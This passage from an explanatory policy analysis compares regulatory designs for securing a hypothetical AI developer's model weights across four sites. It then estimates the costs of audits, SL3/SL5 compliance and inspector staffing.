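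Private certification is easier to use across borders. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are useful in many countries because national accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. A shared table that matched ETSI's requirements to NIST's would let one team check both sets in a single visit. Governments would probably accept this for SL3, but a government worried about foreign spies is unlikely to trust another country's inspectors at SL5.

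### Which design suits Marlow?

| Design | Sites that somebody would probably examine | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A, C, D and Marlow's own work at B | The hosts have no duties of their own |
| Authorisation for federal use | B, and A and C if they affect the model that the government buys | No coverage if Marlow has no federal customers |
| Industry certification | All four, if the consortium's rules require it | Marlow can leave |
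| Self-regulation with public help | Whichever sites Marlow chooses | No compulsory outside check |
| Company-wide private audits | All four, plus any stray copies that the auditors find | Nobody can make Marlow act on the findings |

Federal authorisation has another weakness. Mitch and colleagues would set the required security level by the government data the model handles. If an agency used Marlow's model for personnel records, SL3 or below would be enough, even though the same weights might help a thief launch serious cyberattacks.

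Government-enforced standards come closest to covering everything. Marlow's security plan would have to deal with its infrastructure, staff and suppliers, so inspectors could ask about all four sites. Most of the remaining gaps would be filled if the law directly required hosts to admit inspectors and report incidents, and if the regulator required a company-wide audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose.

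The audits themselves would be affordable. Suppose six specialists spend 20 days at A, 10 at B, 5 at C, 3 at D and 12 on Marlow's company-wide systems, for a total of 50 days. At GSMA's member rate of €4,200 a day for two auditors:

3 × €4,200 × 50 = €630,000

AI security specialists might charge twice as much, which would bring the total to about €1.3 million. Marlow would lose a similar amount if it stopped 10,000 chips for two days.

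Meeting the standard would cost more. If 20 engineers at $400,000 each spent a year putting RAND's SL3 controls in place, Marlow would pay $8 million before buying any equipment. At SL5 it would also need secure buildings and a separate network, and its researchers would work more slowly. The slower research could cost more than the construction, especially if competitors in other countries faced looser rules.

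The regulator might also struggle to find enough inspectors. Mitch and colleagues expect the small number of frontier developers to make oversight easier, but each developer may use many sites. If ten developers had 40 sites each and a team of six spent an average of 10 days at each one:

10 × 40 × 10 = 4,000 team-days per year

If each team worked 200 days a year, the inspections would take 20 teams, or 120 specialists, many of whom could earn far more at the companies they were inspecting. Developers that use the same host could share its audit, which would reduce the number of specialists needed, and licensed private auditors could do some of the work. Until there were enough inspectors, the regulator could start with the buildings where the most capable models are trained or run and inspect the encrypted backup stores later.
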